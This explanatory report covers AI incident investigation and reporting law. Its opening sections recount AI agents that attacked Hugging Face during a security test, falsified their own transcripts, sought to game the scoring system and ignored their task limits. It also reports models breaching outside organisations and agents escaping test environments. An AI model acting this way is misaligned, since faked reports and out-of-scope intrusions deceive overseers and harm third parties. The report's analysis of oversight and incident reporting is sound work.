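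One of the most important findings also came from the third visit. Some agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts to show false results for a command. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed better-hidden ones. METR would not have reported the falsification if the investigation had ended after the planned two days.

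OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Someone with access could resolve this by comparing the two versions of a falsified transcript. Investigators should check an agent's transcript against a record that the agent could not reach, such as the logs of the company it attacked.

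### What were the agents trying to do?

For an investigator, an agent's aim is the result that its actions and written reasoning point towards. OpenAI says the agents looked for solutions to cheat on the test. METR concludes that they mainly sought information about the scoring system, and that solutions mattered less.

By the time of the attack, the agents had worked out how to generate a correct flag without doing the task. But their messages show that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, an idea they had taken from a research paper about ExploitGym. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. An investigator who knew only how the scorer worked would have struggled to explain why the agents kept looking for ways to cheat.

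METR's own figures make the disagreement look smaller. It had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 had both tags. It labeled the scoring system as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR warns that the motives were often hard to separate and that it had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI states its conclusion about the aim with less hedging.

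The difference still matters for the remedy. If agents mostly seek answers, a company can block access to the answers. If they seek ways to make a false result pass, the company also has to protect the scoring system, and it should expect similar behaviour wherever software judges an agent's work.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account by the victim, Hugging Face, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face could see caution in its server logs, but not the agents' written reasoning. METR, which had access to that reasoning, found that agents often noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone.

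### Under what conditions did it happen?

OpenAI had the data to compare how often agents misbehaved in different conditions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, possibly because some of them are impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning also joined the board more often. The two effects may overlap, because an agent with an impossible task tends to use more of its allowance.

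After the incident, OpenAI tested agents with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that the bare test conditions contributed a lot to the incident. An investigator would want to know which model OpenAI used in these experiments, since it had shut down the main one by 25 July.

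These figures can't be read as the rate for a single agent working alone. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the message board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. The messages may have led them to join, or the agents that found the board may already have been the most inclined to break rules. Researchers could safely distinguish between these explanations by giving a random half of the agents a copy of the board with no connection to any real system.

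METR could not run such an experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, but a company could keep one copy for investigators to run in strict isolation, much as police keep a dangerous weapon for testing.

OpenAI also looked for system factors in the main model's training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for solving tasks by unintended means, and out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run, the company found. This makes it plausible that training had strengthened the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security. If so, stronger sandboxes alone would not remove the whole cause.

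### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

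The timing suggests that OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, though the dates alone don't prove it. Such a search is worth doing whenever a competitor reports a new kind of failure, but it is possible only if the records still exist. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under a limit like that, the logs of an April incident would have been gone by July, although a company may keep records of its internal tests for longer.

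A misconfigured test can explain how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they attacked them. An investigator could rerun the tests against simulated organisations, adding clear signs in some runs that the target was real and outside the test. If the models stopped when they met those signs, the configuration was probably the main problem. If they continued, correcting the configuration would not protect outsiders the next time a test was misconfigured.

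### Is a review arranged by the company enough?

The main arguments for such reviews are speed and access. METR's team started work nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it published four weeks later. By the end of a long official investigation, the company might have replaced the model. OpenAI provided unredacted transcripts and twice invited the team back to fill gaps. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

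OpenAI set the limits of the review. The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, and how well OpenAI had investigated. A company has the most reason to judge itself leniently on these questions, and the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says it noted in the report every removal important to the conclusions, including the removal of details about how the main model was trained.

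METR also discloses that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The staff stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the same access as the NTSB once an incident passes a set level of severity, and wanted the law to require that access if companies refuse it. METR wants something similar, though not necessarily through a public body. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations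 of the worst incidents, with the power to run the models and analyse the training data.

OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a rare combination of events, which would weaken the case for a permanent body. But METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, so investigators would have had other cases to work on. The list can't show how common such incidents are, because nobody has counted the runs in which agents behaved well.

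On balance, the case for an independent body is stronger for serious incidents. METR's work shows that outsiders can learn a lot in six days when a company cooperates, but that they can miss important facts because the company chooses the data and questions, even if it doesn't intend to mislead. A public body could combine the two approaches by setting the questions and hiring specialists like METR's to answer them.

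Such a body would need a rule for choosing cases. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and by what it did to avoid detection. That is a reasonable start, but the rule should also consider how much harm resulted. The clinic agent that told a patient she had no appointment would score close to zero on both of METR's scales, even if the scan she missed would have found a cancer.

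## Reporting an incident and learning from many reports

An organisation often has to report a serious failure before it knows the cause. An early report lets a regulator warn others who use the same software, and many reports together can reveal a pattern that no single organisation could notice. Reporting has these benefits only if the law covers the failures that matter and people report them.

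### Who must report, to whom and by when

Reporting laws for AI are new. In July 2025 only China and the EU required reports about general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. The table shows the position in December 2026, with two US schemes for cars and medical devices added for comparison.

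| Rule | Who tells whom | What they report | Time limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | August 2026 on paper, but probably December 2027 for dispatch AI |
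| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" tells the EU's AI Office | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
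| New York, RAISE Act | The developer of a frontier model tells the state | A "critical safety incident", as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US crash order for automated vehicles | The manufacturer or operator tells NHTSA, the road safety regulator | Crashes with the automation in use at the time or just before | 5 days for the most serious crashes, monthly for lesser crashes of driverless cars | 2021; these limits since June 2025 |
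| US medical-device rules | The manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); hospitals and ambulance providers tell the manufacturer, and also the FDA after a death | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report malfunctions that could cause them if repeated | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action; 10 working days for hospitals and ambulance providers | In force for decades |

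The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems under the law as amended in July 2026. A provider that can't establish the facts by the deadline may send an incomplete report and finish it later. Failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

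For general-purpose models, the Act only requires a report without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice specifies the number of days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that providers should send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's 72-hour limit when she signed the law in December 2025.

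California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition covers four situations:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers set in training), and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The laws set the bar at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
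- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, so Article 73 doesn't require near misses to be reported.

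### A failed dispatch AI in the EU

Suppose that an AI sends the wrong ambulances by the wrong roads for a week, and three patients die after long waits. The EU's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk. Its Annex III covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, as EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains. According to the Act's preamble, these systems are high-risk because they make decisions in very critical situations for people's lives, health and property.

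Choosing the ambulance clearly falls under this description, but choosing the road may not. If one product does both, the whole product is probably high-risk. If a separate navigation program in the ambulance picks the road, its supplier could argue that it doesn't dispatch anything. A supplier would look for an answer in the section on emergency calls and dispatch in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Software that follows only rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, so Article 73 might not cover a repeat of London's 1992 failure.

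If the system is high-risk, the provider has at most 10 days to report the deaths. It must report as soon as it suspects that the software caused them, so it can't wait for a coroner's finding or the end of an investigation. An indirect link is enough, which matters here because the patients died of their illnesses and the software only delayed their treatment. If the failure also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit would be two days. A service that had switched back to paper within an hour could reasonably argue that the disruption was reversible.

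The provider is normally the company that supplied the software. An ambulance service that buys it is a "deployer", with a separate duty to tell the supplier about a serious incident. The time limit can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a supplier could lose most of its 10 days if a control room manager does not report it. The purchase contract should name a person at each organisation to handle incident reports, including at weekends.

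The European Commission has also drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident. The law required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published the draft on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A guide by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* reports that the draft counts misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as malfunctions. On that basis, a routing model whose accuracy slowly fell would count as malfunctioning even if it never stopped running.

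Probably none of this applies yet. In July 2026, amendments postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 73, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the text does postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that Article 73 can't apply to dispatch AI until those rules do, although a court could disagree.

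Some ambulance services may have even longer. If a high-risk system was in use before the new date, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service that installs dispatch AI in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have no duties under Article 73 for about three years. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change.

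### The same failure in the United States

In the United States, the same three deaths might not fall under any rule in the table, because no crash was involved and dispatch software is not normally a medical device. A tool that assesses patients' symptoms might be one, though, and an American ambulance provider would then have its own reporting duties.

The frontier-model laws also fit poorly. They apply to the developers of a few very large models, while a typical routing model is small and its seller is not a frontier developer. Even if the dispatch AI was built on a frontier model, the deaths would have to match one of the four situations in the definition. California's "catastrophic risk" covers only certain kinds of event, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An AI that caused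 60 deaths by choosing slow roads would exceed the threshold of 50 but would not fit any of these kinds of event.

Loss of control is the most plausible category. If an AI agent kept reassigning ambulances after dispatchers had ordered it to stop, and a patient died, the developer might have to report it. A death would not qualify if the agent had followed instructions but used an out-of-date map.

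Arnold and Llerena think the definition is too narrow even for the companies it targets. They found it unclear whether these laws would have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was physically injured and each part of the deception category was open to argument. Their main objection is that developers need to know whether a model deceived them before they can tell whether to report, even though reports are meant to help find that out. They also note that the state laws require reports to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

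The EU's rules for general-purpose models did better in that case. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable, but warn that future incidents of this kind may not be.

None of the rules in the table requires anyone to tell the patients' families. In England, a separate "duty of candour" requires health providers, including ambulance services, to tell patients or their relatives about serious safety incidents and to apologise. Families can be important witnesses because they know when they rang, what they heard and how the patient changed during the wait.

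### What to put in the first report

A first report has to be useful without going beyond what is known. Sidhu and colleagues compared templates from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and found that even simple items can be ambiguous. The Commission's template has boxes for the start date, the end date and the date of detection, but does not define these dates.

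The start of a dispatch failure could be the day a map went out of date, the day the software first used the outdated map, or the day the first patient waited too long. The end could be the day engineers corrected the map or the day the last affected patient reached hospital. A service can avoid confusion by reporting all these dates and marking each as known, estimated or unknown.

Sidhu and colleagues also found that the Commission's questions about who was harmed focus on users. The user of dispatch software is the dispatcher, who is usually unharmed. A report on a dispatch failure should put the patients first, including those who waited longer because the software sent their ambulance to someone else.

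The Commission asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves firm conclusions to the final report. The OECD's template has detailed categories of cause from the start, such as human error or overreliance on the system. These make reports easier to compare, but a manager who has to choose one on the third day may pick "human error" because the dispatcher is the only part of the system anyone has examined so far. An answer of "not yet known" is better, provided that somebody is required to replace it later.

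### The rule against altering the system

Article 73 also protects evidence. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first.

Suppose the supplier suspects that a routing model learned from faulty road speeds, and its engineers want to test this by correcting the speeds and retraining the model. If they retrain the only copy, nobody will be able to rerun the disputed decisions on the model that made them. Article 73 would require them to inform the authority first. They could instead retrain a duplicate, which would answer their question without affecting the evidence.

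The rule requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission. The service can also switch the AI off and go back to its fallback, so the rule doesn't force anyone to leave a dangerous system running. Safety and preserving evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to. The hardest case is a service that can't cope without the software and needs it repaired that night. That service should save a complete copy of the system and notify the authority before making the repair. These steps might delay the repair by an hour.

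However, the rule's wording concerns investigations that follow the report, so it isn't clear whether it covers changes a provider makes in the days before it reports. The rule also binds only the provider, so ambulance service staff can change settings or delete recordings without breaking it. A service can close both gaps in its contract by banning changes, including automatic updates, from the moment either side suspects a serious incident.

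### Late notice: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI opened non-public files through a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

There were two delays, and they need different remedies. OpenAI took one to three months to notice the incident, which is a failure of monitoring. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on which day in August it found out. If a 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it had found out on or after 26 August.

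Time limits in reporting laws generally start when the company becomes aware of an incident or concludes that one has happened, so they don't shorten the delay before that point. They can lengthen it by discouraging the company from searching its old logs, since it may find something it then has to report. A regulator could counter this by requiring regular searches, or by treating a company more leniently when it finds an incident itself than when a victim does.

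The second delay mattered because the Australian government could not investigate an intrusion it didn't know about. It may have needed to check which files the agent had opened, look for copies and find out whether other people could get in the same way. Records on its own servers could also have expired before it learned of the intrusion. If the files contained personal information, Australian privacy law could require the agency that held them to warn the people affected, and the delay would have held up any such warning.

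The laws in the table would not have solved this problem even if they had applied, because they require companies to report to a regulator, and one in California or Brussels may not pass the report to an agency in Canberra. Companies that run agents should therefore contact the owner of an affected system directly, on the day they find credible evidence, and say plainly what they don't yet know. They should word the warning carefully because a misread log could alarm people for nothing, but OpenAI could hardly use that risk to justify waiting for weeks.

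### How the shared databases work

Reports to regulators are often confidential, so researchers and other operators rely mostly on three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incident monitor and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository.

| | How entries get in | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public submit reports, and editors write the entries | An alleged harm or near harm that involves AI |
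| OECD monitor | Software collects news articles and classifies them with AI | Actual harm, with hazards labelled separately |
| AIAAIC Repository | Members of the public submit cases | Public events that cause or could cause harm, including automation without AI |

All three depend heavily on what journalists cover. A robotaxi that blocks a street in San Francisco gets a dozen articles, while a dispatch program that adds six minutes to journeys in a rural county gets none, because nobody outside the control room can see the problem. The AI Incident Database also accepts "variants", which are similar to a known case and need not have appeared in the news, so an ambulance service could record such a failure there.

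Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched the three collections for deaths and near-deaths linked to AI. The largest group, with more than 50 incidents, involved robots, but a substantial share of those robots did not use AI. Industrial robots usually follow ordinary programs, for example, and a surgeon controls a surgical robot by hand. Well over 30 of the incidents were fatal crashes of automated vehicles, mostly Teslas, and in many of these crashes it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on.

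Tuovinen also found cases in which people died after following directions from a navigation app, the closest match in his survey to an ambulance sent down the wrong road. His examples of failures in essential services include police software, a ranking of patients waiting for a liver transplant and a program that set staffing levels in a care home, but not ambulance dispatch. Given how the collections are put together, this may only mean that no newspaper has reported a dispatch failure.

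The collections are good for finding out what kinds of failure are possible. An ambulance service that is about to buy routing software can search them for navigation errors and ask the supplier how its product would handle each one. The collections are much worse at showing whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because a rising number of reports doesn't show how often systems fail relative to how much they are used.

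An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use. If a dispatch AI handles 1 million calls and causes 40 incidents one year, then handles 3 million calls and causes 60 incidents the next, the total rises by half but the rate halves, from 40 per million calls to 20. Nobody keeps a reliable count of how often people use most AI systems, so their incident rates usually can't be calculated.

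The number of incidents is uncertain too. If journalists reported 10 percent of failures last year and 20 percent this year, the recorded total would double even if the number of failures stayed the same. Sidhu and colleagues also raise the problem of how to count repeated failures of one system. If a routing fault delays 200 patients, a database could reasonably record one incident or 200. If it counts each fault once, a model with one disastrous fault could look safer than a model with three trivial ones.

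### Two records of one ambulance

On 14 August 2023, a bus hit Sammy Davis, 69, in San Francisco, and he later died. The fire department reported that two stationary Cruise robotaxis had delayed his ambulance and that the delay had contributed to the outcome. Cruise denied this, saying the ambulance had a clear lane to pass. The incident happened seven weeks before the crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

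The title of *Incident 563* in the AI Incident Database states that later reports cleared Cruise. According to the editors' note, city officials said the delay had not contributed to the ambulance patient's death, and the editors kept the entry to show how understanding of the case had changed. But the page still lists the patient among those Cruise's system allegedly harmed, and an automatic classification gives AI as the main cause.

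The corresponding entry in the OECD monitor is titled *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco*. Its AI-generated explanation treats the delay as a direct factor in the death, although the summary above it mentions that Cruise disputes this. The entry links to dozens of articles from late August and early September 2023, but many of them repeat the fire department's claim and so are not independent evidence for it. A notice on the page warns readers not to treat the information as the OECD's official view.

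The AI Incident Database has the better entry, because a person went back and corrected it. But its case for clearing Cruise is weaker than the title suggests. Its description emphasizes that a bus with a human driver hit Davis, which explains his injuries but not the delay. The bus could have caused fatal injuries, and the delay could still have taken away a chance of survival. The statement by city officials would be better evidence, but the entry links only to two news articles.

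An investigator would need to know when the crew finished loading Davis and when the ambulance began to move, and would need video showing whether the cars were in its way. A trauma surgeon would then have to judge whether Davis could have survived if he had arrived sooner. Neither entry contains this information. A researcher counting AI-related deaths by the OECD monitor's labels would include Davis, while someone who read only the other entry's title would leave him out.

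The OECD monitor has a similar entry for 2026, *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns*. According to its summary, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance during an emergency response, and Waymo declined to attend a public safety meeting that officials called. The explanation also covers other complaints, including cars that failed to stop for school buses, and describes the emergency as a mass shooting. It does not give the length of the delay or identify a patient who was worse off because of it.

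The entry therefore doesn't settle whether the Austin case was an incident or a near miss. Any delay probably mattered less if other ambulances could reach the scene by a different street. The ambulance's location record and the radio traffic would show this.

NHTSA's crash order would not have produced a report in either city, because it covers collisions and these cars were standing still. A regulator who relied on crash reports alone would wrongly conclude that stationary cars are safe. To learn about blocked ambulances, the regulator would have to require separate reports or collect them from the ambulance services, which already record when each vehicle stops and starts.

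### How much goes unreported

Hospitals have run reporting systems for much longer than AI companies, and several studies have found that their reports miss much of the harm that patients' records show. In Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), trained reviewers searched the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals for signs of harm caused by medical care. Their main method found 354 harmful events, while staff had reported four through the hospitals' voluntary systems.

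In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured about 14 percent of the harm to patients in the government's insurance scheme for older people. The two studies' figures differ partly because they counted different kinds of events, so neither can be used to estimate total harm from reported harm elsewhere.

The inspector general's study found that, for roughly 60 percent of all the events, staff had not thought of what happened as something to report. Protecting staff from blame can't help when they don't realise there is anything to report, though discussions of under-reporting focus mostly on fear of punishment. A dispatcher may blame traffic for a late ambulance and never suspect the software. Services can deal with this by giving staff a short list of events they must always report, whatever the apparent cause, such as any urgent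 call in which the crew took twice as long as forecast.

A legal duty to report is not enough either, as the history of medical devices shows. In 1986 the US government's audit office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Manufacturers had only recently been required to report problems, and hospitals were not required to until Congress extended the duty to them in 1990. The FDA now gets more than two million device reports a year, but it still warns that they can't be used to work out how often devices fail.

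On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

Since 1976 American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send such reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so the regulator that could punish them doesn't see their names. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and send out warnings about urgent hazards. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system has collected around two million reports.

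That total can't be read as a rate either. The protection from punishment is most valuable to people who expect to get caught, so they are probably more likely to report a mistake that air traffic control would have noticed anyway than one that nobody else saw. The scheme works well because it collects detailed accounts from people who were there, and a single good account can reveal a hazard.

A single ambulance service would have trouble running a confidential reporting scheme alone. If a control room has 12 dispatchers and a report describes a call on a Tuesday night, everyone will know who wrote it. A national scheme covering many services could hide the author's identity much better, and could also reveal when two services are having the same trouble with the same product.

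### Should the law require reports of near misses?

Sidhu and colleagues describe an open dispute about which AI incidents the law should require people to report. The EU requires reports only of serious harm, while Dixon and Frase's proposal for CSET would require reports of all AI incidents and near misses.

Near misses are useful mainly because there are so many of them. Barach and Small (2000), who reviewed reporting schemes in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, put near misses at 3 to 300 times as common as harmful events. The estimate depends heavily on how a near miss is defined, but even at the lower end, a service would learn about a fault sooner from near misses than by waiting for someone to be harmed. People may also talk about near misses more freely because there is no victim who could sue.

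The main argument against a legal duty to report near misses is the workload. Suppose an ambulance service takes 1,000 urgent calls a day, its software proposes the wrong vehicle for 2 percent of them, and dispatchers correct every mistake. That makes 20 near misses a day, or 7,300 a year. If 50 services did the same, the regulator would get 365,000 reports a year, and the few that showed something new would be hard to find.

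A duty to report is also difficult to enforce, because often only the person who made the mistake knows about it. If that person could be fined for staying silent but punished by their employer for the mistake, the safest course is to say nothing and hope nobody finds out. Staff who fear both the fine and the punishment may instead file vague reports about everything, which protect them but are useless to anyone else.

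Mandatory reporting of near misses is still workable, since it already exists. American medical device manufacturers have to report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. European aviation law requires pilots, controllers and others to report a listed set of dangerous events within 72 hours, whether or not they led to an accident. Both schemes require reports only of events defined in advance.

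A similar list for dispatch AI could be short. It might include any case in which the software sent no vehicle to a life-threatening call, kept using data it should have rejected, or kept giving instructions after staff had switched it off. A monthly count would be enough for ordinary wrong proposals that dispatchers correct, much as NHTSA accepts monthly reports of minor crashes. The count should come with the total number of calls, so that the regulator can calculate a rate. Everything else could go to a confidential scheme, where dispatchers can report a bad feeling about the software without having to prove anything.

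## Making recommendations and checking that they hold

After a report identifies a hazard, someone still has to remove it. Investigators can make its removal more likely by stating in each recommendation who will do the work, by when, and what result would show that it had succeeded.

Suppose dispatch software keeps choosing ambulances by positions that are ten minutes old. An investigator could write, "By 1 March, the head of IT will make the software request a new position from any vehicle whose record is more than two minutes old. The change has worked if fewer than one dispatch in 1,000 relies on an older position in each of the following six months." This is better than recommending that staff take more care to check vehicle positions, because no particular person would have to act on that advice and it could never be shown to have failed.

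The better version also puts changing the software ahead of asking dispatchers to be careful. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, ranks remedies similarly. Strong remedies remove a hazard or make a mistake impossible. Medium ones, such as checklists, extra staff and spare equipment, make a mistake less likely or easier to catch. Training, new policies and warnings count as weak.

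A strong remedy can still cause harm. If the engineers made the software ignore every vehicle whose last reported position was old, it would pass over an ambulance in a radio black spot, even one parked round the corner from the patient. Investigators should also say what new harm a remedy might cause and who will watch for it.

### What hospital investigations recommend

*Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?* (Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) applied this ranking to 227 investigations of very serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8 percent were strong, 44 percent were medium and 48 percent were weak, and 72 percent of the investigations produced no strong recommendations. The American hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied also relied heavily on training.

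This is probably partly because an investigation team can arrange a training session but can't redesign a supplier's software. A manager can also prove within a month that everyone attended, while proving that fewer patients came to harm takes much longer.

There is little evidence on whether hospital investigations prevent repeat incidents. Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of root cause analysis in health care and found only two that could show, to some extent, that it had made patients safer. The other investigations may still have worked, because serious incidents are too rare for most hospitals to measure a change. A hospital that has a certain fatal error once every four years on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through the next four years without one, even if it changes nothing. It would learn more by counting how often the conditions for the error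 arise.

A large organisation can check whether a remedy worked by counting the incidents themselves. Veterans Affairs used what it had learned from suicides on its psychiatric wards to write a checklist of physical hazards, and its hospitals then removed those hazards. Watts and colleagues (2017) report that the suicide rate on these wards fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions and stayed low for years. Other changes in care may explain some of the fall, but this is about the best evidence available, and removing physical hazards is a strong remedy.

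### London, New Year's Day 2017

London's ambulance service began using CommandPoint, dispatch software from the US defence company Northrop Grumman, in March 2012, according to The Register's *London ambulances on second try with CommandPoint 999 software* (2012). The software stored its data in an Oracle database, whose Recycle Bin feature keeps deleted tables so that an administrator can restore them.

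About 18 months before the failure, an upgrade stopped the bin from emptying properly. Maintaining its contents used a growing share of the system's capacity. The service normally takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it regularly takes more than 2,500. Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2017, this maintenance used all the remaining capacity, and the software became too slow to use.

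The London Ambulance Service puts the failure at 00:30, while Digital Health's *London Ambulance NY outage linked to high demand* (2017) puts it at 00:14. The software may have started to fail at 00:14, and staff may have stopped using it at 00:30.

Staff switched to paper forms and a card index with the same triage questions as the software. They also lost the live map of ambulances and had to radio each crew for its location. BBC News' *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds* says 2,810 calls came in between 00:30 and 06:00, or more than eight a minute. One caller waited almost 25 minutes for an answer, and some patients waited up to seven hours for an ambulance.

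Working on paper was too slow to keep up, so managers declared a major incident and asked neighbouring ambulance services for help. Those services could do little because it was New Year there too. London then had calls automatically redirected to other emergency services, some as far away as Scotland. These answered 494 calls according to the London Ambulance Service, or 446 according to BBC News.

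Engineers had the software running again within 90 minutes. Staff then had to copy the paper records into it while new calls kept arriving, and full recovery took another four hours. A service that plans only for the time needed to restart its computers will badly underestimate how long the disruption will last.

The service had brought in extra clinicians for the night, and its reviewers found good evidence that the clinicians helped spot waiting patients who were getting worse. The reviewers identified one patient whose treatment the failure might have delayed.

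The man who died was Victor Bede, 53, who had fallen and hit his head in the street in Bayswater. Cooper (2017), in *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve*, gives the times from his inquest that September. A 999 call at 2:18 a.m. went unanswered for nine minutes, until the caller gave up. An operator rang back and gave the case the second-highest priority. When Bede stopped breathing, the operator raised it to the highest, and an ambulance came 12 minutes later, shortly after 3 a.m. The service's head of quality assurance told the court that the wait was unacceptable and that both the computer failure and the number of calls had contributed to it. If the service's timings are right, the software was already running again when the first call came in, so the delay happened while the service was recovering from the failure.

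The coroner found that Bede had died of methamphetamine poisoning. According to BBC News' *Victor Bede*, she said it was impossible to know whether earlier treatment would have saved him. The court heard that there is no antidote, and that only 9 percent of patients whose hearts stop are successfully resuscitated. That figure is a poor guide to how the delay affected his chances of survival, because he was conscious and breathing when the operator first assessed the case. A prompt crew could have been monitoring him before he collapsed, though that might not have saved him.

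### Fifty-five recommendations

The ambulance service and the NHS bodies that oversee it set up four reviews, alongside a technical analysis of the crash. According to BBC News, reviewers found that nobody had maintained the dispatch system between June 2015 and February 2017, although the service had installed six software updates in that time. Staff had identified seven risks to the system, but no one acted on them before the failure. The board did not know enough about these weaknesses.

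The technical analysis and the reviews produced 55 recommendations. By 27 June 2017, London Ambulance Service counted 23 as complete and 32 as in progress. The service published each recommendation's owner, due date, priority and progress, which is more than many organisations do and lets outsiders check what it meant by "complete".

| Recommendation | Status in June 2017 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
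| Empty the Recycle Bin and switch it off | Complete | Engineers did both |
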